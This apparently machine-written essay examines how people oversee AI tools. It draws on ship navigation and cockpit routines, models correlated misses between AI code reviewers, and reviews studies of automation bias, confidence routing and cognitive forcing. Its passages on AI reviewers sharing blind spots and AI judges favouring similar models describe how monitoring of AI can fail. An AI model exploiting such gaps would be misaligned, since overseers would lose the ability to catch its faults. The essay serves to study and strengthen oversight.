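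Toon's case is convincing for paper and much less so for AI. He says Tom wouldn't understand Dutch roll if he merely had the web address of a university course on it, largely because Tom couldn't get at the information easily and would be slow and hesitant. With a current AI assistant, Tom could answer Barbara's what-if questions almost at once by reading out its replies. But Barbara makes every inference herself when she uses paper, so if she draws an arrow the wrong way, she will probably see that the next step makes no sense. If Tom's assistant gets the direction wrong, he will repeat the mistake. For oversight, whether the person makes enough of the connections to notice a wrong one matters more than where the understanding is located.

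Employers can't rely on asking overseers whether they understand what they are approving. Toon distinguishes understanding from the feeling that often comes with it. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) predicts that fluent AI explanations will raise people's sense of understanding more than their recall or their success on new problems, but does not test this.

### Four measurements

An employer can test how well these conditions hold for a particular overseer and tool. Each of the four measurements below is the share of cases the overseer judges correctly in a given situation.

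| Measurement | Situation | Condition it tests | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided accuracy | The overseer has the tool | Person and tool together are reliable | Whether the person contributes anything |
| Accuracy when the tool is wrong | The tool's own verdict is mistaken | Epistemic integration | Whether the person benefits from the tool when it is right |
| Unaided accuracy | The employer takes the tool away | The ability is in the person | Whether the person uses that ability when the tool is there |
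| Transfer | The cases are new and related, and the tool did not address them | Understanding | Whether the person would spot an unrelated kind of fault |

If thinking can extend into tools, aided accuracy is a fair test of what an overseer can do, but Temp would get full marks on it without contributing anything. Heersmink and Knight (2018) discuss aided testing in education. They take up Wheeler's suggestion that students should have their technology with them in exams, and propose ways to assess student and tool together.

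Measuring accuracy when the tool is wrong would expose Temp as soon as his helper was absent. A good tool may take a long time to make enough mistakes for this test, so an employer may have to plant some. Clark describes airport scanners that occasionally show the operator a false image of a suspicious object, which keeps her alert and lets supervisors check that she is. A software company could similarly insert known faults into code and hide the critic's flags for them. The score would depend on the choice of faults, since any reviewer would do well on obvious ones. It would also mean little alone, because a reviewer who contradicted every verdict the tool gave would score 100%.

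Unaided accuracy matters most to those who think that ability has to be in the person. Pritchard has suggested that relying on a tool need not diminish a student's abilities if the tool becomes part of the student's thinking. Cassinadri replies that philosophers don't agree on when a tool qualifies, and that such cases may be rare. A teacher or employer would therefore do better to measure what people can do without the tool than to assume that it has become part of them. The test should remove only that tool. A code reviewer should keep their editor and notes, just as Barbara would need her pencil to show that she understands Dutch roll.

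Transfer is the closest of the four to a what-if question. For example, the critic explains why a password shouldn't appear in a log, and the reviewer later has to judge an error message that displays one, without seeing the critic's verdict. The employer also needs to test the reviewer beforehand, because a reviewer who already knew the principle would pass without learning anything from the critic.

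### Three reviewers with the same critic

All the numbers in this example are invented. A critic judges 200 code changes, half of them faulty, and is right about 180. Three reviewers see the critic's verdicts and judge the same changes. One checks the verdicts against the code, one copies them, and one distrusts the critic and ignores them. Afterwards, each reviewer judges 40 new changes, half of them faulty, involving a kind of fault the critic had explained. Before working with the critic, all three could only guess at faults of that kind.

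| | Checks the critic | Copies the critic | Ignores the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided accuracy | 92% (184 of 200) | 90% (180 of 200) | 75% (150 of 200) |
| Accuracy when the tool is wrong | 60% (12 of 20) | 0% (0 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Unaided accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Transfer | 75% (30 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) |

With the critic's help, the reviewer who checks its verdicts and the one who copies them are almost equally accurate. They disagree about 20 changes, and the one who checks is right about 12 of them, which could easily be luck. The one who checks is clearly more accurate when the critic is wrong, but the highest score on that measure goes to the reviewer who ignores the critic and makes the most mistakes overall. The one who checks and the one who copies are equally accurate without the critic, so the one who copies has the skill to disagree with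 it but doesn't use it. Only the reviewer who checks has learned anything from the critic's explanations.

The measurements are connected. If the critic is right in a share *p* of cases, and the reviewer is right in a share *a* of those cases and a share *b* of the rest, then

aided accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

A reviewer who checks the critic's work is right about 96% of the time when the critic is right (*a*) and 60% of the time when the critic is wrong (*b*). For a reviewer who copies the critic, *a* is 100% and *b* is zero. If *a* and *b* stay the same while the critic improves, copying is more accurate than checking once the critic is right more than about 93% of the time. With a critic that is right 97% of the time, the reviewer who copies scores 97% and the one who checks scores 94%, because the reviewer who checks is usually wrong when overruling the critic. A company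 that judged its reviewers only by their accuracy with the critic's help would then reward them for not checking.

If a new coding agent lowers the critic's accuracy to 70%, the reviewer who checks falls to 85%. The reviewer who copies falls to 70%, below the 75% of the reviewer who ignores the critic. If all the company's reviewers had learned to copy, none would disagree with the critic, and the company might first learn of the problem from its customers.

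## Oversight as work shared among people, instruments and procedures

Even if every reviewer at a company copies the AI critic, someone else, such as a tester who runs the code, may still catch the critic's mistakes. Whether a fault reaches customers depends on all the people, tools and checks it has to get past. Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as work that people, instruments and procedures do together.

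In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) treat everything that takes part in a thinking process as part of it, whether that is one brain or the whole bridge of a ship. A process can be spread among the members of a group, between a person and the objects around them, and over time, when earlier work changes what later work requires. In *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018) explain that the extended mind thesis starts from one person and concerns what else belongs to that person's mind, whereas distributed cognition doesn't need a person at the centre. Researchers who use distributed cognition can therefore set aside Otto's beliefs and study where information goes and what happens to it.

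### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) traces his work on navigation to a day in 1980 on the bridge of a US Navy ship, which he had boarded to study its steam engines. Near land, such a ship needs a team of up to ten people to fix its position, usually every three minutes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of the book, describes this routine.

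1. An observer on the side of the ship points a telescopic sight at the lighthouse and reads off its bearing, which is its direction in degrees clockwise from north. The lighthouse is now a number, 107.
2. The observer reports the number over an intercom.
3. A recorder on the bridge writes it in a log and repeats it aloud.
4. The plotter sets a tool like a protractor to 107 and draws a line through the lighthouse on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on this line.
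5. The plotter does the same for two other landmarks. The three lines form a small triangle, and the ship is inside it or close by.
6. From time to time, the team compares the result with the depth of the water, the radar and an estimate from the ship's speed and course.

The observer doesn't need to know where the ship is, and the plotter doesn't need to see the lighthouse. Senior members may understand every job, but at any moment nobody is following everything that is going on.

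Seifert and Hutchins observed teams like this on several ships for *Learning from Error*. The teams made surprisingly many mistakes but caught and corrected nearly all of them, so someone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected how many they had made.

If the observer misreads a bearing of 107 degrees as 117, the plotter can't detect the mistake from only two lines, because any two lines cross somewhere unless they are parallel. With three lines, the mistake shows in the size of the triangle they form. If the lighthouse is two miles away, an error of 10 degrees shifts its line by about a third of a mile, which makes the triangle noticeably large.

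Seifert and Hutchins conclude that people can catch an error only if they have access to it, know enough to expect something different, and have attention to spare. Their perspective also matters. An observer may see a bearing as just three digits on a scale, so 117 looks as plausible as 107. The plotter has to turn the digits into a direction, so a wrong bearing is more likely to look odd. Observers might catch more of their own mistakes if their instrument showed the full compass circle, but an observer who knows roughly what number to expect may also be more likely to see that number. The plotter's check would then be less independent of the observer's reading.

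Sailors begin with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and later move on to plotting, the same order the information follows. A plotter who receives a strange bearing has therefore usually taken bearings before and knows how they go wrong. Seifert and Hutchins don't think anyone designed the system with this in mind.

They also describe a novice who was asked at noon, with the ship west of the harbour, how much farther west it could go and still be back by four. He measured how far the ship sails in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance. If the ship was already an hour out, it would reach his mark at three and get home at seven. In that case, he should have set aside the hour needed to get home from the ship's current position and halved the other three, which gives another hour and a half west. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected that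 the ship couldn't reach that mark and be back in time. The sailor could see from the novice's working what the novice already understood, and could fit the explanation to it.

Other people within earshot can also learn from a correction like this. Seifert and Hutchins use the term "horizon of observation" for the part of teammates' work that a team member can see or hear. But a wide horizon also brings distractions, and a busy colleague may have time only to complain about a mistake, which teaches little.

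Some ships also have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for errors. This leaves one fewer person to do the work, and the evaluator may catch a mistake later than someone doing the work would have. But one person is always responsible for checking whether the position on the chart matches the ship's surroundings.

### Speed cards and markers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studies a smaller task in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliner. As the plane slows to land, the pilots extend panels that reshape the wings for slower flight. If they extend them too late, the plane may stall, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift. The right speeds for extending the panels depend on the plane's weight.

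About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds. The card gives a minimum speed of 227 knots with the panels in, lower speeds for each further setting, and 128 knots for landing. The pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide small markers to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. When the needle approaches a marker, the pilot flying the plane calls for the next setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.

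Hutchins says that the cockpit remembers the speeds. The markers on the airspeed dial help pilots without improving their memories, because pilots can see whether the needle is near a marker instead of remembering a speed such as 227 and comparing it with the current speed.

Before landing, each pilot compares their own speed markers with the other pilot's and with the card. But suppose the first pilot had opened the booklet at the card for a much lighter plane. Every speed would be too low, yet the markers would still match each other and the card. A pilot might catch the error by noticing that the speeds were unusual for this plane, or by comparing the weight printed on the card with the true weight on a display a few inches away. Otherwise, the cross-checks would miss it, because both pilots' markers would have been set from the same wrong card.

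New equipment can remove checks that its designers did not know about. Hutchins found that pilots used the width of a marker on the airspeed dial, about ten knots, to see at a glance whether they were within five knots of their target speed. The engineers had chosen that width for other reasons. Hollan and colleagues report that manufacturers inadvertently removed features pilots had relied on when they replaced the round dials with digital strips. The designers had assumed the dial was just a way to display a number, which is rarely how pilots thought of their speed.

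### Two AIs and a signature

If a company has one AI write code, a second AI review it and a person sign it off, it may produce software that nobody involved understands. The software can still be safe, since the navigation team also works without anyone following every step. But the system has to catch its errors, and someone has to be able to repair the system when it stops catching them.

Suppose the reviewing AI sends its objections straight back to the coding AI, and the two continue until no objections are left. The person sees only the finished code and an approval. They don't see that the coding AI tried four ways of storing passwords, or that the reviewing AI rejected three and withdrew its objection to the fourth after an argument. The whole exchange may be in a log, but the person signing off on the code has to decide to open it, whereas a sailor on the bridge overhears a correction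 without trying to. Like someone who sees only a ship's finished positions, the person can't tell how many mistakes the system makes along the way. If that number doubles, they may find out only when some of the mistakes get through.

The career path also disappears. If AI does the work that junior programmers used to do, the company will eventually have nobody with experience of that work to sign off on it.

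This makes the system harder to repair. After a major mechanical failure, the crew that Hutchins studied improvised a new way to divide up the work, which soon became routine. The senior members knew the other jobs, which presumably helped. If a reviewing AI starts to approve bad code, someone has to find out why and check the code by other means until the AI is fixed, and a person who has only ever seen approvals is badly prepared to do either.

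The company could recover some of what it has lost by having the person read a random sample of complete exchanges every week, or judge some changes before seeing the AI's verdict. Sending them only the cases on which the AIs are unsure or disagree would take less of their time, but they could miss mistakes that both AIs make with confidence.

### When reviewers miss the same faults

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first one misses. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of the faults that the first missed, so 4% of all faults go undetected. If they always miss the same faults, 20% go undetected and the second reviewer contributes nothing.

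Correlation measures where a pair falls between these extremes, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of faults and the correlation is *r*, then

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 4% plus half of 16%, or 12%, so three times as many faults get through as with independent reviewers.

| Correlation | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 | Faults that only the second reviewer catches | Chance that the second misses a fault the first missed |
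|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

The correlation is the share of the second reviewer's contribution that the company loses. At 0.5, the company gets half of what an independent reviewer would add.

Adding more AI reviewers of the same kind may hardly reduce the share of faults missed. Suppose every reviewer of that kind misses the same one fault in nine, and each also misses a random 10% of the rest. Each reviewer alone would then miss 20% of all faults, and the correlation between two reviewers' misses would be 0.5. Two reviewers together would miss 12%, and a hundred would still miss 11%. A person who misses half of all faults would be a better second reviewer than another such AI, provided the person's misses are independent of the first AI's, because the two together would miss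 only 10%.

However, people's misses aren't always independent. A person who has already read the AI's approval may look less carefully. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) raises a similar concern about forecasting, where a group judges well largely because its members make different errors, which may no longer be the case if they all consult language models.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coding AI may share its blind spots. If a company measured the reviewer's 20% miss rate on faults that people had planted, the reviewer's miss rate on the coding AI's own faults could be much higher.

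### How similar the models are

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are independent, so a high rate of agreement proves little. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an earlier measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

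Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would agree if their errors were independent. For the two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults, it is 68%, since both would catch 64% and both would miss 4%. If they in fact miss 12% of faults in common, they agree on 84%. This is 16 points above expected agreement, out of a possible 32, so the similarity is 0.5, the same as the correlation. Goel and colleagues' own version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

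Researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because accurate models tended to resemble the judges and also earned higher scores. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had been more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

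Switching to another developer's model may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

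This is good evidence against assuming independence by default, but it doesn't give the correlation for any particular pipeline. Goel and colleagues measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and they used models from 2024 or earlier that are much weaker than current ones. They also note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the favouritism. To show that, they would have to make a model less similar without making it less capable. A company could measure the correlation between its own reviewers by planting faults and counting how many both miss.

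It could also add checks that don't depend on a model's opinion, such as running the code. A program that crashes will do so whatever the reviewers believe about it. Such tests catch only faults that show up when the program runs, and only if someone has thought to test for them.

### The person who has to decide

If a whole system does the thinking, it is easy to lose sight of the person who signs off on the result. In his review of Hutchins's book, the sociologist Bruno Latour approvingly reads it as showing that there is no point in asking what is in the plotter's mind, and that one can only observe how the plotter combines bearings, orders and a chart into a line. He expects psychology to resist Hutchins because, he says, the discipline exists to place thinking inside an individual with consciousness and responsibility. An overseer does need to be such an individual, because when a whole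 team fixes a ship's position, each member can assume that someone else will notice the rocks.

Hutchins persuasively replies that following information through the system shows in more detail than the official procedure what each person has to do. For example, he shows that to follow the procedure's instruction to set the markers, a pilot must read a number from the card, hold it in mind, find it on a dial where many of the marks have no numbers, and move the marker there. He also shows where this is likely to go wrong, most often because the pilot swaps two digits.

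Button (1997), in *Book Review*, thinks one could remove the language of cognitive science from Hutchins's book without weakening its description of what the navigators do. He may be right, but an employer can use the description without deciding whether a ship or a cockpit thinks.

The reply works only if someone has assigned the tasks. Gaube and colleagues accept that several people often share oversight, such as an operator who checks single outputs, an expert who takes borderline cases and developers who watch the system over time. They want each person to have explicit tasks and responsibilities. Who deserves blame in such a system is a separate question.

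A task in Hutchins's sense specifies what the person should look at and what would count as a mistake. "Read the code that handles passwords, without the AI's summary, and confirm that it never writes a password to a log" is a task in this sense, but "Approve the change" is not, because it specifies neither. If a company can't describe the signer's job this specifically, the signer probably isn't catching any mistakes.

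## How people use an AI's advice at the moment of judgement

Even when a company tells a code reviewer exactly what to check, the reviewer must still decide how much weight to give an AI critic's opinion of the same code. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on this question. In many of them, people judge a set of cases with an AI's advice, some of which is wrong, and the researchers compare their accuracy with that of people working alone and that of the AI alone.

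Over-reliance means following a tool's wrong advice when one would have done better alone. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that was right. For example, a reviewer who has seen too many false alarms may dismiss a real alarm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Those doctors would presumably have done better if they had trusted it more.

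Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion instead of searching for evidence oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by deleting a sound line of code because an AI critic flagged it, and an error of omission by overlooking a leaked password because the critic didn't flag it. Anchoring is a related problem in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it, even if they then look at the evidence.

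Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%, so a test with only correct suggestions would have shown little benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%.

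### What the person adds to the tool

The earlier formula for aided accuracy is easier to use here with new letters. If *a* is the tool's accuracy, *c* is the person's accuracy when the tool is correct, and *w* is their accuracy when it is wrong, then

aided accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

A person who always defers to the tool scores *a*, the same as the tool alone. To score higher, they have to correct more mistakes than they introduce by overruling the tool when it is right.

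### Sending people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues tested an AI fact-checker that far outperformed its human raters (87.7% against 75.1%), so raters who checked everything had little room to improve on it. The researchers therefore tried confidence-based routing, in which people judge only the cases where the AI is unsure.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format. They took the majority verdict of the remaining runs as the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. This was better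 than either achieved alone, a result researchers call complementarity.

The gain is real but small, partly because only about 111 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The AI was confident enough about the other 125 that no one checked them, so even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Sending people more sentences would have let them check more of the mistakes, but also more sentences that the AI judged better than they did. Above a confidence threshold of about 74%, the advantage over the AI alone disappeared. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

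Routing cases to a person depends on the AI being less certain when it is wrong, and overall accuracy doesn't measure this. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on audits of patient records and calculated how many audits a clinician would have to review for the AI and clinician together to reach a set level of reliability. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, a clinician would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

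### Ten ways to present the same research

People judging the uncertain sentences might still benefit from the AI's help, even though it was less accurate than they were on those sentences. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output:

- the search results it had found
- the evidence, meaning word-for-word quotations it had selected from web pages
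- its reasoning about each claim in the sentence
- its verdict
- its confidence in that verdict

A tenth group saw a debate made up of two outputs, an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was not. The table compares each group with the unaided raters on the 280 sentences. "No clear change" means any difference could easily be due to chance.

| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
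|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Reasoning without an overall verdict (two versions) | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
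| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with evidence produced a significant gain in overall accuracy, from 67.3% for unaided raters to 73.3%. The AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences, so the formula gives 0.605 × 79.3% + 0.395 × 64.0% = 73.3%, the figure that Jain and colleagues report. The same calculation for the unaided raters gives 67.4%, which supports using the 67.3% in the paper's appendix as the baseline rather than the 69.3% in one of its captions.

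Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 69.8% of the time overall. This implies that they were right on only about 45% of the sentences where the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people who had no help. The AI's advice raised their overall accuracy by about nine points through the sentences it got right and lowered it by more than six through those it got wrong. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that the full output was slightly useful, and would miss that it made raters much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

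The choice between the two designs also depends on which cases reach the rater. If both groups kept the same values of *c* and *w*, showing the full output would work better than showing the evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. A company that tested its tool on ordinary cases might therefore choose to display verdicts. If it then added routing that sent its people the hard cases, that display might be the wrong one.

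The evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the quotations were sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. They counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, whatever the quality of its research. So the result supports hiding an unreliable conclusion from the rater, but it doesn't show that people can resist misleading evidence. A tool that picked its quotations to support a false claim could do more harm than this one did.

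Several warnings that the AI could mislead them evidently didn't stop raters from over-relying on it, and neither did a financial incentive. In a further experiment, raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters offered this bonus correctly rated 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, up from 61.4% without the bonus. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences.

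The debate group had the lowest overall accuracy, 64.9%, though this wasn't significantly below the baseline. Its members showed no sign of over-reliance, but they also didn't benefit when the AI was right. Jain and colleagues caution that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, and that the debate was twice as long as the next longest form of help. Many raters may have ignored it. The debate was also limited to a single exchange of arguments, and other experiments have tested debate under more favourable conditions.

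### When the raters had practised

Jain and colleagues later ran another round of experiments with the same pool of raters. Unaided raters now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the earlier unaided group, and 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3%. Practice seems to have improved these raters' accuracy about as much as the evidence had improved that of less practised raters.

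The two gains were not additive. Practised raters did no better with the evidence than without it, and when they saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together, their accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. With routing and majority votes, accuracy on the whole set reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who had the evidence.

This matters for the company choosing between an AI critic and a month of training, because a critic that helps a novice may be useless to the same person a few months later. The company would not know unless it repeated the test. A trial with inexperienced staff is also a poor guide to how a tool will affect experts' work.

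Many of the raters, though, had already worked with the AI in earlier experiments, and some had done fact-checking for other teams. They might have improved through repetition, or by watching where the AI searched and what it quoted. The weaker raters may also have stopped taking part. Telling these explanations apart would require one group that practised with the tool and another that practised without it. There were no such groups, so the results don't show that practice can replace the tool.

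Practice may also explain part of the study's best result. Jain and colleagues report 91.3% accuracy when people with the evidence judged the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But the 91.3% comes from an extra run open to anyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% comes from the first wave. Since practised raters later reached 90.3% without help, perhaps half of the two-point gain came from practice. The majority-vote figures don't establish how much the raters improved, because the paper gives the first wave's majority-vote accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

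### Why the better partner usually does better alone

Raters who judged all 1,918 sentences with the AI's help did not beat the AI alone, which is the usual result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

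When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone, they were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 69% of the time. In another, people classified pictures of birds. Alone, they were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time.

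Because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference must come from how people used it. With the hotel reviews, people must have overruled at least 5% of the AI's correct verdicts to end up below 73%. With the birds, they must have been right on at least 63% of the pictures that the AI got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it, which fits these numbers well. This is a reason for overseers to build up knowledge of the subject, because someone who can't do the task has little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

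When an AI is more accurate, people have fewer of its mistakes to catch and more correct verdicts to wrongly overrule. Some of the losses would therefore probably occur even if people were just as good at telling its correct verdicts from its mistakes.

Margondai and colleagues point out that most of these experiments predate current language models and that many used simple classifiers, so they may be a poor guide to working with today's AI. A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, partly addresses this concern. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers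 at each stage themselves, so the agents may have made errors, but such errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier pattern from an almost entirely different set of studies.

The new analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts in advance, and in nearly all the others the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Most companies would set up a reviewer with a critic this way, and it may be one of the less promising arrangements. Jain and colleagues' routing instead divides the work by case, so the person's verdict counts only where the person is likely to do better than the AI.

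### Making people think first

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), most remedies for over-reliance either encourage people to consider the evidence themselves or help them understand how reliable the AI is. Cognitive forcing does the first by interrupting people at the moment of decision, for instance by making them answer before they see the AI's answer. Answering first also deals with anchoring.

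*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this added a note when the AI's confidence was low. The rest used one of the forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

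When the AI was wrong, people without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. Those who saw its suggestion immediately did so 8% of the time, and those with a forcing design did so 27% of the time. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. Across all the meals, they picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since the AI was wrong about one meal in four, the formula implies that forcing lowered *c* from roughly 72% to 67% while it raised *w*. People who had to think for themselves caught more of the AI's mistakes but made a few more of their own. For an ordinary user, this is hardly worth the effort. An overseer might still prefer forcing, because an overseer is there to catch the tool's mistakes, and one missed fault can do far more harm than one false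 alarm.

Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. A company that chose its review software by asking reviewers what they liked could therefore pick the one that made them least careful. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, also benefited more from forcing.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested forcing on people who used AI for writing. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, people prompted to consider the assumptions behind the AI's plan were less accurate than people given no prompts,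 while people asked what-if questions were the most accurate. Accuracy evidently depends on what an interface makes people think about, and nobody has a reliable rule for choosing what that should be.

The effort needed to check an AI's answer may be a more useful clue to whether people will over-rely on it. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more as an AI's output gets harder to verify. This would help explain why quotations worked well for Jain and colleagues' raters, who could compare a quotation with the sentence in a few seconds. For a code critic, the equivalent might be an input that makes the program fail, which the reviewer can run. A paragraph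 arguing that the code is unsafe takes much longer to check, so it is easier for the reviewer to just believe it.

### Faulty advice from chatbots

Chatbots give advice in fluent prose, and people can choose whether to ask for it. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

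The doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%. If the faulty recommendations affected only the three cases they concerned, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have done alone. But it does show that a course on the weaknesses of AI didn't fully protect them from its errors.

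Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people who worked alone. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

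In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

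Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treating it as one's own judgement. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, which is deliberately handing over a particular task, as with a calculator. The term is a little unfair because it suggests a failure of character. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot still solved more of the puzzles (about 51%) than people without it. They also had no reason to expect sabotage from a chatbot that would normally answer such questions well. Deferring to it was therefore a reasonable way to solve puzzles, though it would be a bad way to oversee an AI.

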